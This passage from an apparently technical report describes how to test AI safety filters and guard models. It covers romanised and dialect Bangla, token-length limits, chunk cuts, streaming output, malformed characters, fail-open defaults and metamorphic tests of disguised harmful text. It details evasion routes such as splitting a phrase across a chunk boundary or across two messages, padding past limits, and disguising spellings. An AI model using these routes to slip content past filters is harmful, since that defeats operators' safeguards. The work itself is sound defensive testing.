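Romanising the prompts had a much larger effect than mixing languages within them. PolyGuard's and IndicGuard's miss rates roughly doubled, from about 30% to more than 60%, although the words stayed the same. The average miss rate of the six LLM judges rose from 47.0% to 63.4%.

Most of the judges' errors were underestimates. They labelled only 0.8% of the safe prompts as unsafe, but the safe prompts were easy. The researchers had created 576 of the 698 by using templates to turn product complaints into customer-service requests. The low false-alarm rate may not hold for harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

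Llama Guard 3 was the only model in the table that missed fewer prompts when they were romanised. It may have flagged more of them because the writing was unfamiliar, as Llama Guard 4 apparently did with altered Russian, but its miss rate alone is not enough to tell whether this was the reason.

Writing a language in Latin letters can sometimes make it easier for a model to process. Gupta and colleagues describe research in which romanising a language helped because tokenisers cut Latin text into larger, more familiar pieces. However, that research used romanised text to help a model with tasks such as labelling words. A guard model also has to match the text to a rule, and its training data may not have included any romanised examples of harmful requests.

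Real romanised Bangla may be harder than the version in the experiment, which Kabir and colleagues generated automatically and did not check by hand. A language model is likely to spell a word more consistently than thousands of people who each spell it by ear.

### Six written forms of Bangla

Hassan and Hossain (2026), in *BanglaVeilGuard*, divided written Bangla more finely. Their benchmark, from August 2026, covers six forms:

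- standard Bangla;
- romanised Bangla;
- Bangla script with English nouns, which they call code-mixed;
- Latin script with English nouns, which they call Banglish;
- "noisy" Bangla with informal spellings and errors;
- regional dialects.

A tester could use the first four forms to separate the effect of script from that of mixing languages. They can romanise a prompt, mix languages in it, or do both, and check whether the effect of doing both is the sum of the separate effects. But the published scores for existing guard models combine all six forms.

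| Guard model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B | 44.8% | 13.3% |
| Nvidia Nemotron-SG 8B | 58.3% | 35.6% |
| BanglaVeilGuard | 11.5% | 20.0% |

These scores are far below Qwen3Guard's results on PolyGuard's test, where the 4B version in its strict setting averaged an F1 of 86.3% on prompts. A filter that does well in Arabic, Korean and Russian can still miss nearly half the harmful messages in everyday Bangla. The tests also differ in other ways, so language is not the only possible reason for the gap.

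The sample is also smaller than it appears. Hassan and Hossain describe a test set of 354 prompts, 204 of them unsafe, but most of the percentages fit a set of 96 unsafe prompts and 90 others. With 96 unsafe prompts, Qwen3Guard's 44.8% miss rate is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 55%. Hassan and Hossain also built BanglaVeilGuard themselves and trained it on prompts from the same sources as the test set.

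The benchmark's figures for chatbots' answers are even less reliable. A program searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals and counted an answer to an unsafe prompt as harmful if it found none. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 93.8% of unsafe prompts harmfully. Hassan and Hossain note that many of its answers stopped at the 128-token limit, possibly before a refusal appeared.

For dialect speakers, the problem was that the new filter blocked too much. With BanglaVeilGuard in front of Claude, the system refused 73.3% of harmless or merely sensitive prompts in dialect, compared with 40.0% in standard Bangla. Few unsafe dialect prompts got through, so the filter would have scored well on dialect in a test that measured only misses.

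Dialect may not explain all of these refusals. The dialect prompts came from a collection of regional hate speech rather than from rewriting the standard prompts, so the two sets also differ in subject. The dialect figure also appears to come from just 15 prompts. The noisy prompts, which were rewritten from standard ones, were refused 46.7% of the time, only slightly more often than the standard Bangla prompts.

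### Confused replies that count as safe

A guard model's miss rate can rise sharply without a proportional rise in harmful answers. Kabir and colleagues recorded how six general-purpose models answered harmful prompts, then calculated how many harmful answers would remain if a guard model had blocked the prompts it flagged. With PolyGuard as the guard, the models would have fulfilled 19.6% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 22.5% in romanised Bangla, although PolyGuard's miss rate was 32.7% for Bangla script and 60.4% for the romanised form.

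This is partly because some of the models understood romanised Bangla poorly. Without a filter, Command A+ fulfilled 32.0% of harmful requests in Bangla script but only 17.8% in romanised form. On offensive messages that called for a helpful reply, it responded appropriately to 71.0% in Bangla script but only 25.2% in romanised form. Poor comprehension explains both drops better than increased caution does, because Command A+ also labelled 87.8% of the romanised unsafe prompts safe.

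GPT-4.1 mini went the other way. It fulfilled 44.2% of harmful requests in Bangla script and 53.0% in romanised form.

*Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a 2026 Cohere Labs post by a volunteer team, describes a scoring problem that arises when a model doesn't understand a prompt. The team wrote harmful prompts that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, had native and near-native speakers check them, and gave them to Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model. Many replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, because the model responded in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced nonsense. The team added a third label, "confused", for these replies.

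The model refused 66% of the prompts, gave confused replies to about 30%, and gave harmful answers to about 4%. A test that recorded only whether a reply was harmful would have rated it 96% safe. If a later version understood the confusing prompts, the share of harmful answers would rise to only about 6% if it refused those prompts as often as the others, but to about 34% if it answered them all. The confused replies don't show which is more likely.

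Cohere Labs tested only one untuned model, and the post gives no sample size, so 30% may be far from typical. Zhang and colleagues found much less confusion when they tested the Grok models on prompts written entirely in one language. About 2.2% of replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bangla were confused. After they removed those replies, the rate of harmful answers was still at least six percentage points higher in English than in each of the other three languages, so confusion does not explain why Grok did worst in English.

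### Separating the causes

A filter may fail in another language because its training lacked examples, the translator changed the request, the request means something different in another culture, or the filter cannot read the text. Each experiment rules out some of these causes by holding something constant.

| Comparison | What stays constant | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompts in several languages | Intended meaning | The total effect of language, with all four causes combined |
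| Item response theory | Intended meaning, model and general difficulty of the language | Weakness throughout a language from trouble with single prompts |
| The same words in another script | Words and cultural setting | The effect of script from those of translation and culture |
| The same base model with other training data | Model design and test prompts | The effect of training examples from that of the base model |
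| Replies with a "confused" label | Prompts and model | Refusal from incomprehension |

The change of script gives the clearest result. PolyGuard missed nearly twice as many prompts when they were romanised, and since the words were the same, neither culture nor vocabulary can explain the difference. Apart from any transliteration errors, the remaining possible explanations are a lack of romanised training examples and poor handling of romanised text.

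Kabir and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of MuRIL, a small language model for Indian languages, on Bangla-script, mixed and romanised prompts. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for four grades of severity.

| Training examples | Test in Bangla script | Test on mixed text | Test on romanised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2% | 76.3% | 39.4% |
| Mixed | 81.2% | 85.9% | 42.9% |
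| Romanised | 44.7% | 34.6% | 80.2% |
| All three | 87.8% | 88.3% | 84.4% |

The copy trained on Bangla script failed on romanised text even though MuRIL's original training included transliterated sentences. This fits mismatched generalisation, since MuRIL could probably read the romanised prompts to some extent. The high scores would probably be lower on new material, because the training and test prompts came from the same sources.

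The same table shows that skills carried over fairly well between Bangla script and mixed text, so a filter may not need separate examples of every mixture. *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026) cites a similar result from earlier research on hate speech. A classifier trained on separate Hindi and English examples reached an F1 of 60% on messages mixing the two languages, and adding mixed examples raised it only to 63%.

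Poor translation explains little of the average difference between languages but can ruin individual test items. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bangla prompts, and found 40 to be poor or unintelligible and another 66 to have noticeable faults. In Bangla, a prompt about hot-wiring a car had become one about warming a car, and it had one of the largest values of τ in the study. Across all prompts, however, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. MultiJail is supposed to contain human translations, so tests that rely on unchecked machine translation may suffer more. The silent refusals in Li and colleagues' first Chinese test were an extreme example.

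The evidence on culture is weaker. Native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One prompt involved a US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Zhang and colleagues consider such mismatches a plausible contributing factor. To show that culture caused the gaps, they would need to find fewer mismatches among well-translated prompts with small values of τ.

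BanglaSafe, one of the six sources in Kabir and colleagues' study, was written in Bangla from the start and draws on Bangladeshi court records and news reports. The LLM judges graded only 9.0% of its prompts correctly in Bangla script, the lowest figure for any source. That figure overstates the effect of culture, because most BanglaSafe prompts belong in the most severe grade, which the judges rarely used for any source.

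The models responded appropriately to 53.9% of the BanglaSafe prompts, compared with 79.6% of the most severe prompts from all sources combined. The need for local knowledge may explain much of that difference, but the subjects may too, since BanglaSafe covers offences that the translated collections may not. Tests made only from translated English prompts would leave out these requests.

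## Boundary inputs at length limits, chunk edges and malformed strings

A boundary input may get past a filter even if it is in plain English, with no cipher or unfamiliar script to make it hard to read. This happens when part of the input never reaches the filter or when the filter returns no usable verdict. The surrounding software then determines what happens to the text. A system *fails open* if it passes text when a check fails, and *fails closed* if it blocks the text.

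| Input | What the filter may do | What the system may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Text over the length limit | Ignore the excess, return an error or skip the check | Pass the text if the part checked looks clean; after an error or skip, pass or block by default |
| Banned phrase across a chunk cut | Judge each half separately | Pass it, because neither half matches |
| Unfinished answer in a stream | Judge only the part written so far | Show the user some text before blocking the rest |
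| Empty or blank message | Return a low score or crash | Pass it on a low score; after a crash, pass or block by default |
| Invalid or unassigned characters | Delete, replace or reject them | Pass a text that differs from the one the filter checked |
| Rarely trained token | Return an unreliable score | Treat the score like any other |
| Score close to the threshold | Change its verdict between runs | Pass the text once and block it the next time |

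### Length limits in current products

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* is a pair of small classifiers designed to detect attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. They process 512 tokens at a time, about a page of English. Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scanning each one. A developer who overlooks this advice may check only the first page of a long document.

The text filter in Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, a manual page from around 2024, accepts up to 10,000 characters per request. Another check, which looks for copied lyrics, recipes and articles in a model's answers, also has a minimum of 110 characters. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the filter for attacks returns an error if a text is too long. A program is less likely to mistake an error for a clean result than to accept a "safe" verdict on half the text as one.

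Google Cloud sets the limits of its filter service, Model Armor, in tokens. The filters for harmful content and attacks handle up to 10,000 tokens, and the one for sensitive data, such as credit card numbers, handles up to 130,000. A 50,000-token contract is therefore short enough for the sensitive-data filter but too long for the others. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* equates a token to about four characters, so 10,000 tokens are about 40,000 characters of English, four times Microsoft's limit. Google Cloud warns that the number of tokens its filters support can vary for other languages.

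Limits also change. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a limit of 2,000 tokens for every filter in the entry for 28 May 2025. On 28 July, the attack filter's limit rose to 10,000. According to an older version of Google Cloud's overview, detection was less accurate on texts over the limit, but the service returned no error. The July update introduced a separate "skipped" result. Testers should therefore give the date when they report how a filter handles long texts.

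Each Model Armor filter now reports a match, no match or a skipped check. For an overlong text, it reports a match if it finds one and a skip otherwise. A developer might write the rule "block if there is a match" or the rule "pass only if the filter reports no match". Both rules give the same outcome for short texts, but when the filter reports a skip, the first passes the text and the second blocks it.

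Besides length, Google Cloud lists server errors and permission problems as reasons for a skipped check. Until 27 February 2026, Model Armor also skipped a request if the developer had specified one language and the software detected another. An app that labelled every message as English could have sent a Spanish pizza order to the chatbot unchecked.

Other limits apply to the number of items in a text. Model Armor scans only the first 256 web addresses, so a tester would place marked links at positions 256 and 257.

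There is less evidence about accuracy on long texts within the limit. According to Li and colleagues, the maker of Jev warns that irrelevant text makes Jev's verdicts less accurate but gives no figures. Li and colleagues' own padding test found little effect. Most of the other experiments on altered text used short messages, so their miss rates do not measure how well a filter finds one harmful sentence in a long document.

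### Testing a limit of 512 tokens

Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of a range, for example by writing "fewer than 512" when they mean "at most 512". Boundary-value analysis is a software-testing method that concentrates test cases at those edges. For a limit of 512 tokens, the tester tries messages of 0 and 1 tokens, then 511, 512 and 513.

Suppose the pizzeria's filter reads only the first 512 tokens of a message. "Pineapple" consists of two tokens, "pine" and "apple", so the filter compares every pair of neighbouring tokens with those two. It gives each pair a score of 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise, and blocks the message if any pair scores 1. The tester pads the long messages with "pizza", which is one token.

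| Length | Message | Correct result | Toy filter's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | Nothing | "Empty" | Error |
| 1 token | "pizza" | Pass | Error |
| 511 tokens | "pizza" 509 times, then "pineapple" | Block | Block |
| 512 tokens | "pizza" 510 times, then "pineapple" | Block | Block |
| 513 tokens | "pizza" 511 times, then "pineapple" | Block | Pass |

The two shortest messages contain no pairs of tokens, so there is no highest score and the program stops with an error. In the longest message, "pine" is token 512 and "apple" is token 513, so the filter reads only the first half of "pineapple".

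The table includes the 512-token message to catch a programming mistake that would make the filter read only 511 tokens. The filter normally handles this message in the same way as the 511-token one, and its result is the only one in the table that the mistake would change.

The tester should also try the 513-token message with "pineapple" at the start, where the filter ought to find it, and a harmless version with "mushrooms" at the end. If the filter blocks the harmless version too, it is rejecting the message for its length.

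The actual limit on message length may differ from the documented one. Many classifiers add a marker token at the start and end of each text, and both count towards the limit, so a 512-token limit leaves 510 tokens for the message. A tester therefore needs to count tokens with the filter's own tokeniser and lengthen the message one token at a time until the result changes.

### Chunk cuts and overlaps

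The pizzeria's owner could cut long messages into chunks of 512 tokens and block a message if any chunk matches. In a 1,000-token message, the cut falls between tokens 512 and 513. The tester places "pineapple" just before the cut, across it and just after it. The owner then changes the second chunk to start at token 512, so the chunks share one token.

| Position of "pineapple" | No overlap | Overlap of one token |
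|---|---|---|
| Tokens 511 and 512 | Block | Block |
| Tokens 512 and 513 | Pass | Block |
| Tokens 513 and 514 | Block | Block |

A phrase of *k* tokens always appears whole in at least one chunk if neighbouring chunks share at least *k* − 1 tokens and the phrase fits in one chunk. One shared token is enough for "pineapple", but a 20-token sentence needs 19. Meta advises splitting long prompts but does not specify an overlap.

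Larger overlaps require more checks. For a text of *n* tokens, where *n* is more than 512, and an overlap of *o* tokens, the number of chunks is

1 + ⌈(*n* − 512) / (512 − *o*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 10,000-token text needs 20 chunks without overlap, 23 with an overlap of 64 tokens and 39 with an overlap of 256. More chunks also mean more chances of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks and the errors are independent, it will block about 18% of harmless texts that have 20 chunks.

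Overlap between chunks cannot restore context that lies beyond the overlapping text. Suppose a customer pastes a long list headed "Foods I'm allergic to", and "pineapple" appears 600 tokens below the heading. A guard model that receives only the second chunk may classify the list as an order. It may also miss a harmful request if the words that make it harmful are in an earlier chunk.

Checking a split text can also take a long time. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* covers AISIX, a gateway that passes messages between applications and language models. AISIX splits text into chunks of up to 10,000 characters and checks them one after another. It limits the time for each check but not for the whole series. A million-character text needs 100 checks, which would take 50 seconds at half a second each. The customer's app may time out before the last result arrives.

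The boundary between two messages can split a word, just as a chunk boundary can. Model Armor checks each prompt and answer separately, and Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, a plugin that connects another gateway to Google's service, checks only the user's last message by default. A customer might send "Can I have a pizza with pine" and then "apple, sorry, my phone sent that too early." The chatbot processes both messages together, but the filter never receives the whole word "pineapple".

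### Unfinished answers in a stream

Chatbots usually display their answers as they write them. An output filter can hold back each piece until it passes a check, which delays the answer. It can also let the text through and stop the stream when it finds a problem, but the user may have already read the problematic part.

Amazon's filters hold text back by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). Cisco offers a proxy that combines the two methods. With its standard settings, the proxy holds the first 1,024 bytes, checks them and releases them. It then checks the accumulated text each time at least 500 more characters have arrived. Because each check includes the earlier text, the proxy can find a phrase split across two pieces, but nearly 500 new characters may reach the user between checks. These checks only match patterns, much like a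 word list. The proxy does not run its LLM judge on each piece, so a veiled description of pineapple could get through even if the judge would have detected it.

Smaller pieces reduce the delay but give the filter less context. For example, a filter might check "Add pineapple to your pizza" before the next words arrive, "at home, because we don't serve it." Model Armor has offered a preview of streaming since 12 May 2026, with no token limit in its real-time mode. Each verdict may still cover only part of the text, since a filter can process a stream of any length in small pieces.

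A tester can measure the miss rate, which a checking schedule does not show, by giving the filter complete answers first, then the same answers in pieces, and comparing the verdicts. The tester should also record how many characters the user receives before the stream stops.

### Empty, damaged and rare text

A message made only of spaces becomes empty when software trims it, and one made only of invisible characters becomes empty when software removes them. The software should therefore check for an empty message after both steps. Otherwise, the filter may receive an empty message and crash, as the toy filter did.

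Text can also be damaged in storage or transmission. In UTF-8, "ñ" consists of the bytes 195 and 177. If software that cuts text by bytes separates the two, neither is valid on its own. A strict decoder stops with an error, a more tolerant one inserts a replacement symbol, and others delete the invalid byte.

As with normalisation, the filter and the chatbot may then work on different texts. If a stray byte is in the middle of "pineapple", the filter's decoder may insert a replacement symbol, so the word no longer matches, while the chatbot's decoder deletes the byte and recovers the word. An operator can avoid this by decoding each message once and giving both programs the result.

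Unassigned characters are numbers that Unicode has not yet matched to a character. Later versions of Unicode assign some of them, including to new emoji. A filter with an old character table would treat a new emoji as unassigned, so if it rejected all unassigned characters, it would block harmless messages from people with newer phones.

Some tokens in a model's vocabulary get almost no training. This can happen when developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username that appears thousands of times in the first collection may get its own token but be almost absent from the second. The numbers that represent the token then stay close to their random starting values, so a filter's score for text containing it may be unreliable.

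The experiments by Zhuo and colleagues do not show how often such tokens change a verdict, because they mainly split ordinary words into characters and fragments. A developer could count how often each vocabulary entry occurs in the training data, add the rarest to harmless and banned pizza orders, and compare the scores with and without them.

### Scores close to the threshold

Boundary-value analysis also applies to the score. If the pizzeria's filter is meant to block messages that score at least 0.5, the tester should try scores of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, since a programmer may have written "more than" instead of "at least".

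Verdicts can vary between runs, so a message scored near 0.5 may pass once and fail the next time. In the policy Li and colleagues used, a small change near the review threshold usually leads to an extra review rather than an immediate block, because blocking normally requires a probability of 0.70. Testers can run borderline messages several times and report how often each one passes.

### Guard models that answer instead of classifying

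Llama Prompt Guard 2 can output only a label, but most guard models generate text, so they may produce something other than a verdict. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, published in November 2025, Richard Young tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and found that two sometimes answered the request. Nvidia's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In one example, Nemotron played a customer-service agent and asked for an order number.

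A program identified these answers by looking for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate. Young suggests that the behaviour comes from the chat models that developers turn into guard models, and that the later safety training does not always override it.

Some of the answers contained harmful material, which could reach users if an operator displayed the guard model's output. Even if the answer stays hidden, the software still has to extract a verdict from it. It may find neither "safe" nor "unsafe", or it may find "safe" in a sentence such as "It's safe to bake pineapple on a pizza" and pass the message. Accepting a label only in the expected position prevents such false matches but leaves more replies without a verdict.

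Young's figures for the Granite model suggest how much the default can matter. The model correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, leaving 37.6% unaccounted for. It correctly passed 65.7% of harmless prompts and flagged 25.7%, leaving 8.6%. Young does not explain these gaps, but unreadable replies are a likely cause. If they account for all of the missing results, the default would have this effect:

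| Treatment of unreadable replies | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the prompt | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| Block the prompt | 12.5% | 34.3% |

The answers Young identified are too few to explain the gaps, so the model must also have produced other unreadable replies. Similarly, when Young tried seven styles of instruction with Nemotron, between 13% and 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no valid verdict.

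A developer can avoid searching the reply by using the probability formula for the two labels, but this can hide the failure. In the earlier pizzeria example, raw scores of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe" gave "unsafe" a probability of 0.88. The formula ignores every other word, so the result would still be 0.88 if "Of", the start of "Of course", had a raw score of 8. If those three words were the only options, the two labels together would have less than 0.3% of the probability. The software should treat the verdict as missing when that share is very low.

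### Choosing a default

Vendors handle missing verdicts differently. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unavailable, unreachable or has an internal error. AISIX blocks the request by default if the filter fails or times out. Since version 3.14, Kong's plugin has also blocked requests when Model Armor returns a result type it does not recognise. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, that gateway's logging mode for the same service never blocks a message but records failed checks separately from successful ones.

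Failing closed makes the chatbot unavailable whenever the filter is down, which may be hard to justify for a pizzeria. But an operator can handle outages differently from overlong or malformed messages. An outage affects messages regardless of their content, and retrying may help. An overlong or malformed message can cause the same failure every time someone sends it. The operator could, for example, retry after a server error but ask the customer to shorten an overlong message.

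The logs also need to distinguish these cases. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that an answer without a block signal does not prove that a check ran, and recommends counting skipped and failed checks separately from clean verdicts. A tester can test this by switching off the filter in a test system, sending "I put pineapple on pizza", and checking both the customer's screen and the log.

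## How test suites are built

A test suite is a set of inputs that a tester can rerun whenever a filter changes. Most suites for content filters follow one of two designs from software engineering. In *functional testing*, the tester writes small groups of labelled cases, with each group meant to isolate one of the filter's abilities. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester alters an input without changing its meaning and checks whether the filter's verdict stays the same.

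### Functional tests

Suppose the pizzeria's owner relaxes the ban so that customers may mention pineapple but still can't order it on a pizza. These are the results of testing the old word list with a small functional suite written for the new policy.

| Ability tested | Message | Correct verdict | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain order | "I want pineapple on my pizza." | Block | Block |
| Order spread over two sentences | "I love pineapple. Put some on my pizza." | Block | Block |
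| Negation | "Don't put pineapple on my pizza." | Pass | Block |
| Question about another dish | "Is there pineapple in the fruit salad?" | Pass | Block |
| Missing letter | "I want pinapple on my pizza." | Block | Pass |

If nearly all real messages about pineapple were plain orders, the word list would score well on a random sample of them. The owner would find the other failures only by scoring each group separately.

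The best-known suite of this kind is HateCheck (2021), which has 29 groups of English test cases for hate speech detectors. Its developers chose the groups after reviewing earlier research and holding 21 interviews with staff of organisations that deal with online hate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the design to ten more languages, with 36,582 short statements in all. About 70% are hateful, and the rest look similar but are harmless, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it.

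Röttger and colleagues tried out the suite on a detector they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its F1 score, averaged over hateful and harmless text, was 76.3% on Italian posts it had not seen before and 69.6% on the Italian part of the suite. In that part of the suite, the detector recognised 95.0% of the statements that explicitly dehumanised a group, but it correctly passed only 37.9% of those that quoted hate to denounce it and 33.6% of those that negated a hateful phrase. It was apparently reacting to key phrases, much as the pizzeria's word list does.

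Twelve of the groups contain altered spelling. Some alterations, such as swapped or missing letters, appear in most of the languages. Others apply to only one, such as Arabizi, an informal way of writing Arabic in Latin letters. The detector caught 60.9% of the hateful statements in Arabizi, its lowest score on any of the Arabic spelling groups. All the Hindi statements are also in Latin letters, and Hindi had the lowest overall score of the ten languages. Röttger and colleagues suggest that skills transfer less well to languages unlike the training languages, but the script may also have contributed, since filters did much worse on romanised text in the Bangla experiments.

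All twelve spelling groups contain only hateful statements. A detector that flagged every misspelled word would therefore score 100% on them.

*HateCheckHIn* (2022) combines 28 groups of tests based on HateCheck with six new ones for multilingual messages, using Hindi as the base language. Every model tested did very poorly on the multilingual groups.

### Metamorphic tests

A functional test needs a correct label for every case. A metamorphic test needs only a rule, called a metamorphic relation, about how two verdicts should compare. If *f*(*x*) is the filter's verdict on message *x*, and *T* is an alteration that keeps the meaning, the usual relation is

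*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

If a filter blocks "I want pineapple on my pizza" but passes "I want pinapple on my pizza", one of the two verdicts must be wrong, because the misspelling doesn't change the meaning. A tester can conclude this without knowing whether the policy allows pineapple.

But the relation also holds when a filter makes the same mistake on the original and the altered message. A filter that passes every message, for example, satisfies every relation of this kind. Testers therefore still need some labelled items to find errors that an alteration leaves unchanged.

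Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MTTM*, used metamorphic testing on commercial content filters. To find out how people disguise harmful text, they drew 2,000 messages from public collections of posts and texts from Twitter, a British forum about spam texts, the shopping site Taobao and Chinese online communities. Three annotators judged 1,476 to be harmful and 121 of those to be deliberately disguised. They sorted the disguises into eleven types of alteration and wrote a metamorphic relation for each.

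They then tested Google's Perspective, Baidu AI Cloud and Huawei Cloud. For each service, they kept only the harmful messages that it flagged in their original form. In most tests, a program then altered the likely keywords, which were words common in harmful messages but rare elsewhere. The *error-finding rate* is the share of altered messages that the service failed to flag. The table gives the rates for abusive messages.

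| Alteration | Google | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 19.4% | 28.0% | 75.9% |
| Characters split into parts | 30.9% | 16.3% | 52.7% |
| Symbols inserted | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Ordinary characters inserted | 72.7% | 12.1% | 56.2% |
| Character masked with an asterisk | 50.8% | 19.8% | 50.3% |
| Characters swapped | 64.3% | 10.2% | 54.8% |
| Words translated | 57.7% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
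| Sound-alike spelling | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |
| Abbreviation | 83.9% | 22.7% | 63.4% |
| Words split by a space | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless text added | 41.7% | 24.7% | 0.0% |

All three services recognised every message with the eleventh alteration, which joins neighbouring characters into one, such as "rn" into "m". The table has eleven rows because the researchers tested two kinds of insertion. Across all types of harmful content, the paper's summary gives maximum rates of 83.9% for Google, 51% for Baidu and 82.5% for Huawei. Baidu's rate for abbreviated spam was 52.2%, slightly above the maximum given in the summary.

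The figures for abbreviations may overstate the services' errors. The program replaced English keywords with their first letters, so "pineapple" on its own would become "p". A service that passes "I want p on my pizza" hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The results for sound-alikes are better evidence of a weakness, because sound-alikes keep more of the word and were the most common disguise in the real messages.

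The rates cover only messages that a service had caught in their original form. Huawei missed 917 of the 1,515 original abusive messages, so its rates are based on the other 598. The rates are also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because the researchers appear to have tested Google's service in English and the other two in Chinese.

Combining alterations sometimes made messages harder to detect. Google's miss rate on pornographic messages was 66.4% with one alteration to characters and one to words, compared with 51.6% for the most effective single alteration. But in five of the eight pairings of service and content type, at least one single alteration caused more misses than the mixtures.

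These results are from 2023, and the companies have had more than three years to change their services. Later that year, in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent on blurred, rotated or scribbled-over pictures of harmful text, and reported error-finding rates of up to 100%. Because the test used pictures, it doesn't update the figures for typed text. The 2026 comparison between the commercial judge Jev and five LLM judges has more recent results for typed text, but it covers none of the three services in the table.

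### What outside testers cannot observe

An outside tester sends text to a service and receives a verdict, perhaps with a score. The tester can tell that an alteration changed the verdict, but usually not why. For example, Baidu's service caught every message with inserted symbols. Wang and colleagues point to a Baidu patent that describes removing unusual characters before checking. The patent makes that explanation likely, but outsiders can't confirm that the service used the patented method.

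They also suggest that Baidu's filter was weaker on spam because the company earns most of its money from advertising. Their data cannot confirm this, because an outside tester gets the same verdict whether the filter fails to recognise a message or the company chooses to tolerate it. Matched pairs reduce this problem. If a service blocks a plain message but passes an altered version with the same meaning, a tolerant policy is an unlikely explanation.

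Scores help testers distinguish a slight change from a large one, which they cannot do if the filter returns only "pass" or "block". If removing a letter lowers a message's score from 0.51 to 0.49, the message was already close to the threshold. A fall from 0.95 to 0.05 suggests that the filter no longer recognises the message at all.

A service's verdict on a text may also differ from what a product does with that text. A social network that uses Perspective could add its own word list or send doubtful posts to human moderators. An operator testing its own system can record the text at each stage, including after normalisation, to find the step where the word "pineapple" disappeared.

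### Policy, seed items and harmless twins

A test suite starts with a written policy, which testers need to label each item. The pizzeria's new policy might read, "Block any request to put pineapple on a pizza. Pass everything else." That settles the question about the fruit salad, but not "Could you put pineapple on the side?" The owner should decide such cases before anyone runs the filter, so that the filter's results don't influence the labels.

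The tester then writes *seed items*, the plain messages that will be altered. Seeds should include easy and difficult cases, and the tester should keep those that the filter gets wrong, because an operator also wants to know which messages escape in plain form and because an alteration occasionally corrects a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues started only from messages that the filter already caught, which gives a clear measure of each alteration's effect but can't show either of these results.

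Each harmful seed also needs a harmless counterpart. Wang and colleagues altered only harmful messages, so their test could not reveal false alarms like those the Granite Guardian models raised. The spelling groups in the multilingual suite have the same limitation.

Twins should match in form as closely as possible. "Pineapple" and "mushrooms" both have nine letters, so swapping one for the other keeps the message the same length. If the lengths differ, a filter may seem to detect harm when it is only reacting to length, as the probe did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

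### Choosing alterations from observed use

Test suites built from real messages are less likely to test for weaknesses that nobody encounters. In Wang and colleagues' sample, sound-alikes appeared in about 44 of the 121 disguised messages, abbreviations in 19 and words from another language in 18. The shares for all eleven types of alteration add up to about 119%, which implies that some messages combined more than one.

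The rarer alterations in these counts rest on only a few examples. Joined characters came from a single message, and padding with harmless text from three. In the picture study, Wang and colleagues found 240 disguised pictures among 5,000, and seven of the 21 alterations they derived appeared in only one picture each. A few examples are enough to justify including an alteration in a test suite, but not to estimate how often people use it.

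Collections of past messages also miss any disguise so effective that nobody noticed the message, and they soon fall behind new slang. The messages were mostly written for other people, who rarely read Base64 or ROT13 at sight, and none of the eleven alterations is an encoding of this kind. A chatbot may be able to decode such text, so a test suite for its filter should add forms that the chatbot can read even if few people can.

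An operator can look for more alterations in its filter's logs, user complaints and appeals. Appeals are especially useful for finding false alarms, such as a misspelled mushroom order that the filter blocked.

### Checking that people and the model can still read the text

Altering a message sometimes changes its meaning. For example, removing one letter turns "pears" into "peas". A filter that applies a policy about pears should then give a different verdict, and counting that as an error would make the filter look worse than it is.

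Wang and colleagues guarded against this by having two annotators rate 1,100 altered sentences, 100 for each type of alteration, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.51 for whether the text was still harmful and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it. When judging harmfulness, the annotators saw one sentence at a time, in random order, so they could not compare an altered sentence with its original.

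An average can hide one bad alteration, though. If ten alterations had scored 4.76 and the eleventh only 2, the average would still have been 4.51. Testers should report readability separately for each alteration, especially severe ones such as abbreviations. They can also ask readers to write out the original message, as the annotators in *SinoGlyphBench* did with single characters. A reader who can restore "pineapple" has understood it, whereas a high rating could be a guess based on the rest of the sentence.

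A tester should separately check whether the protected model can read the altered messages, because it may read a cipher that people can't or fail on a spelling that people find easy. The tester can give it the altered harmless twins and ask for a plain version of each. Suppose the model restores "mushrooms" in 45 of 50 messages with one alteration but in none with another. The filter's misses on the second alteration are less urgent for that model, but the tester should keep those items because a more capable model may read them later.

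The check uses harmless twins because a model might refuse to restate a harmful message it has understood, and if it did restate the message, it would create another copy of the harmful text. The check is only approximate, since a model may recognise a common word like "mushrooms" more easily than a rare one.

### Writing items in several languages

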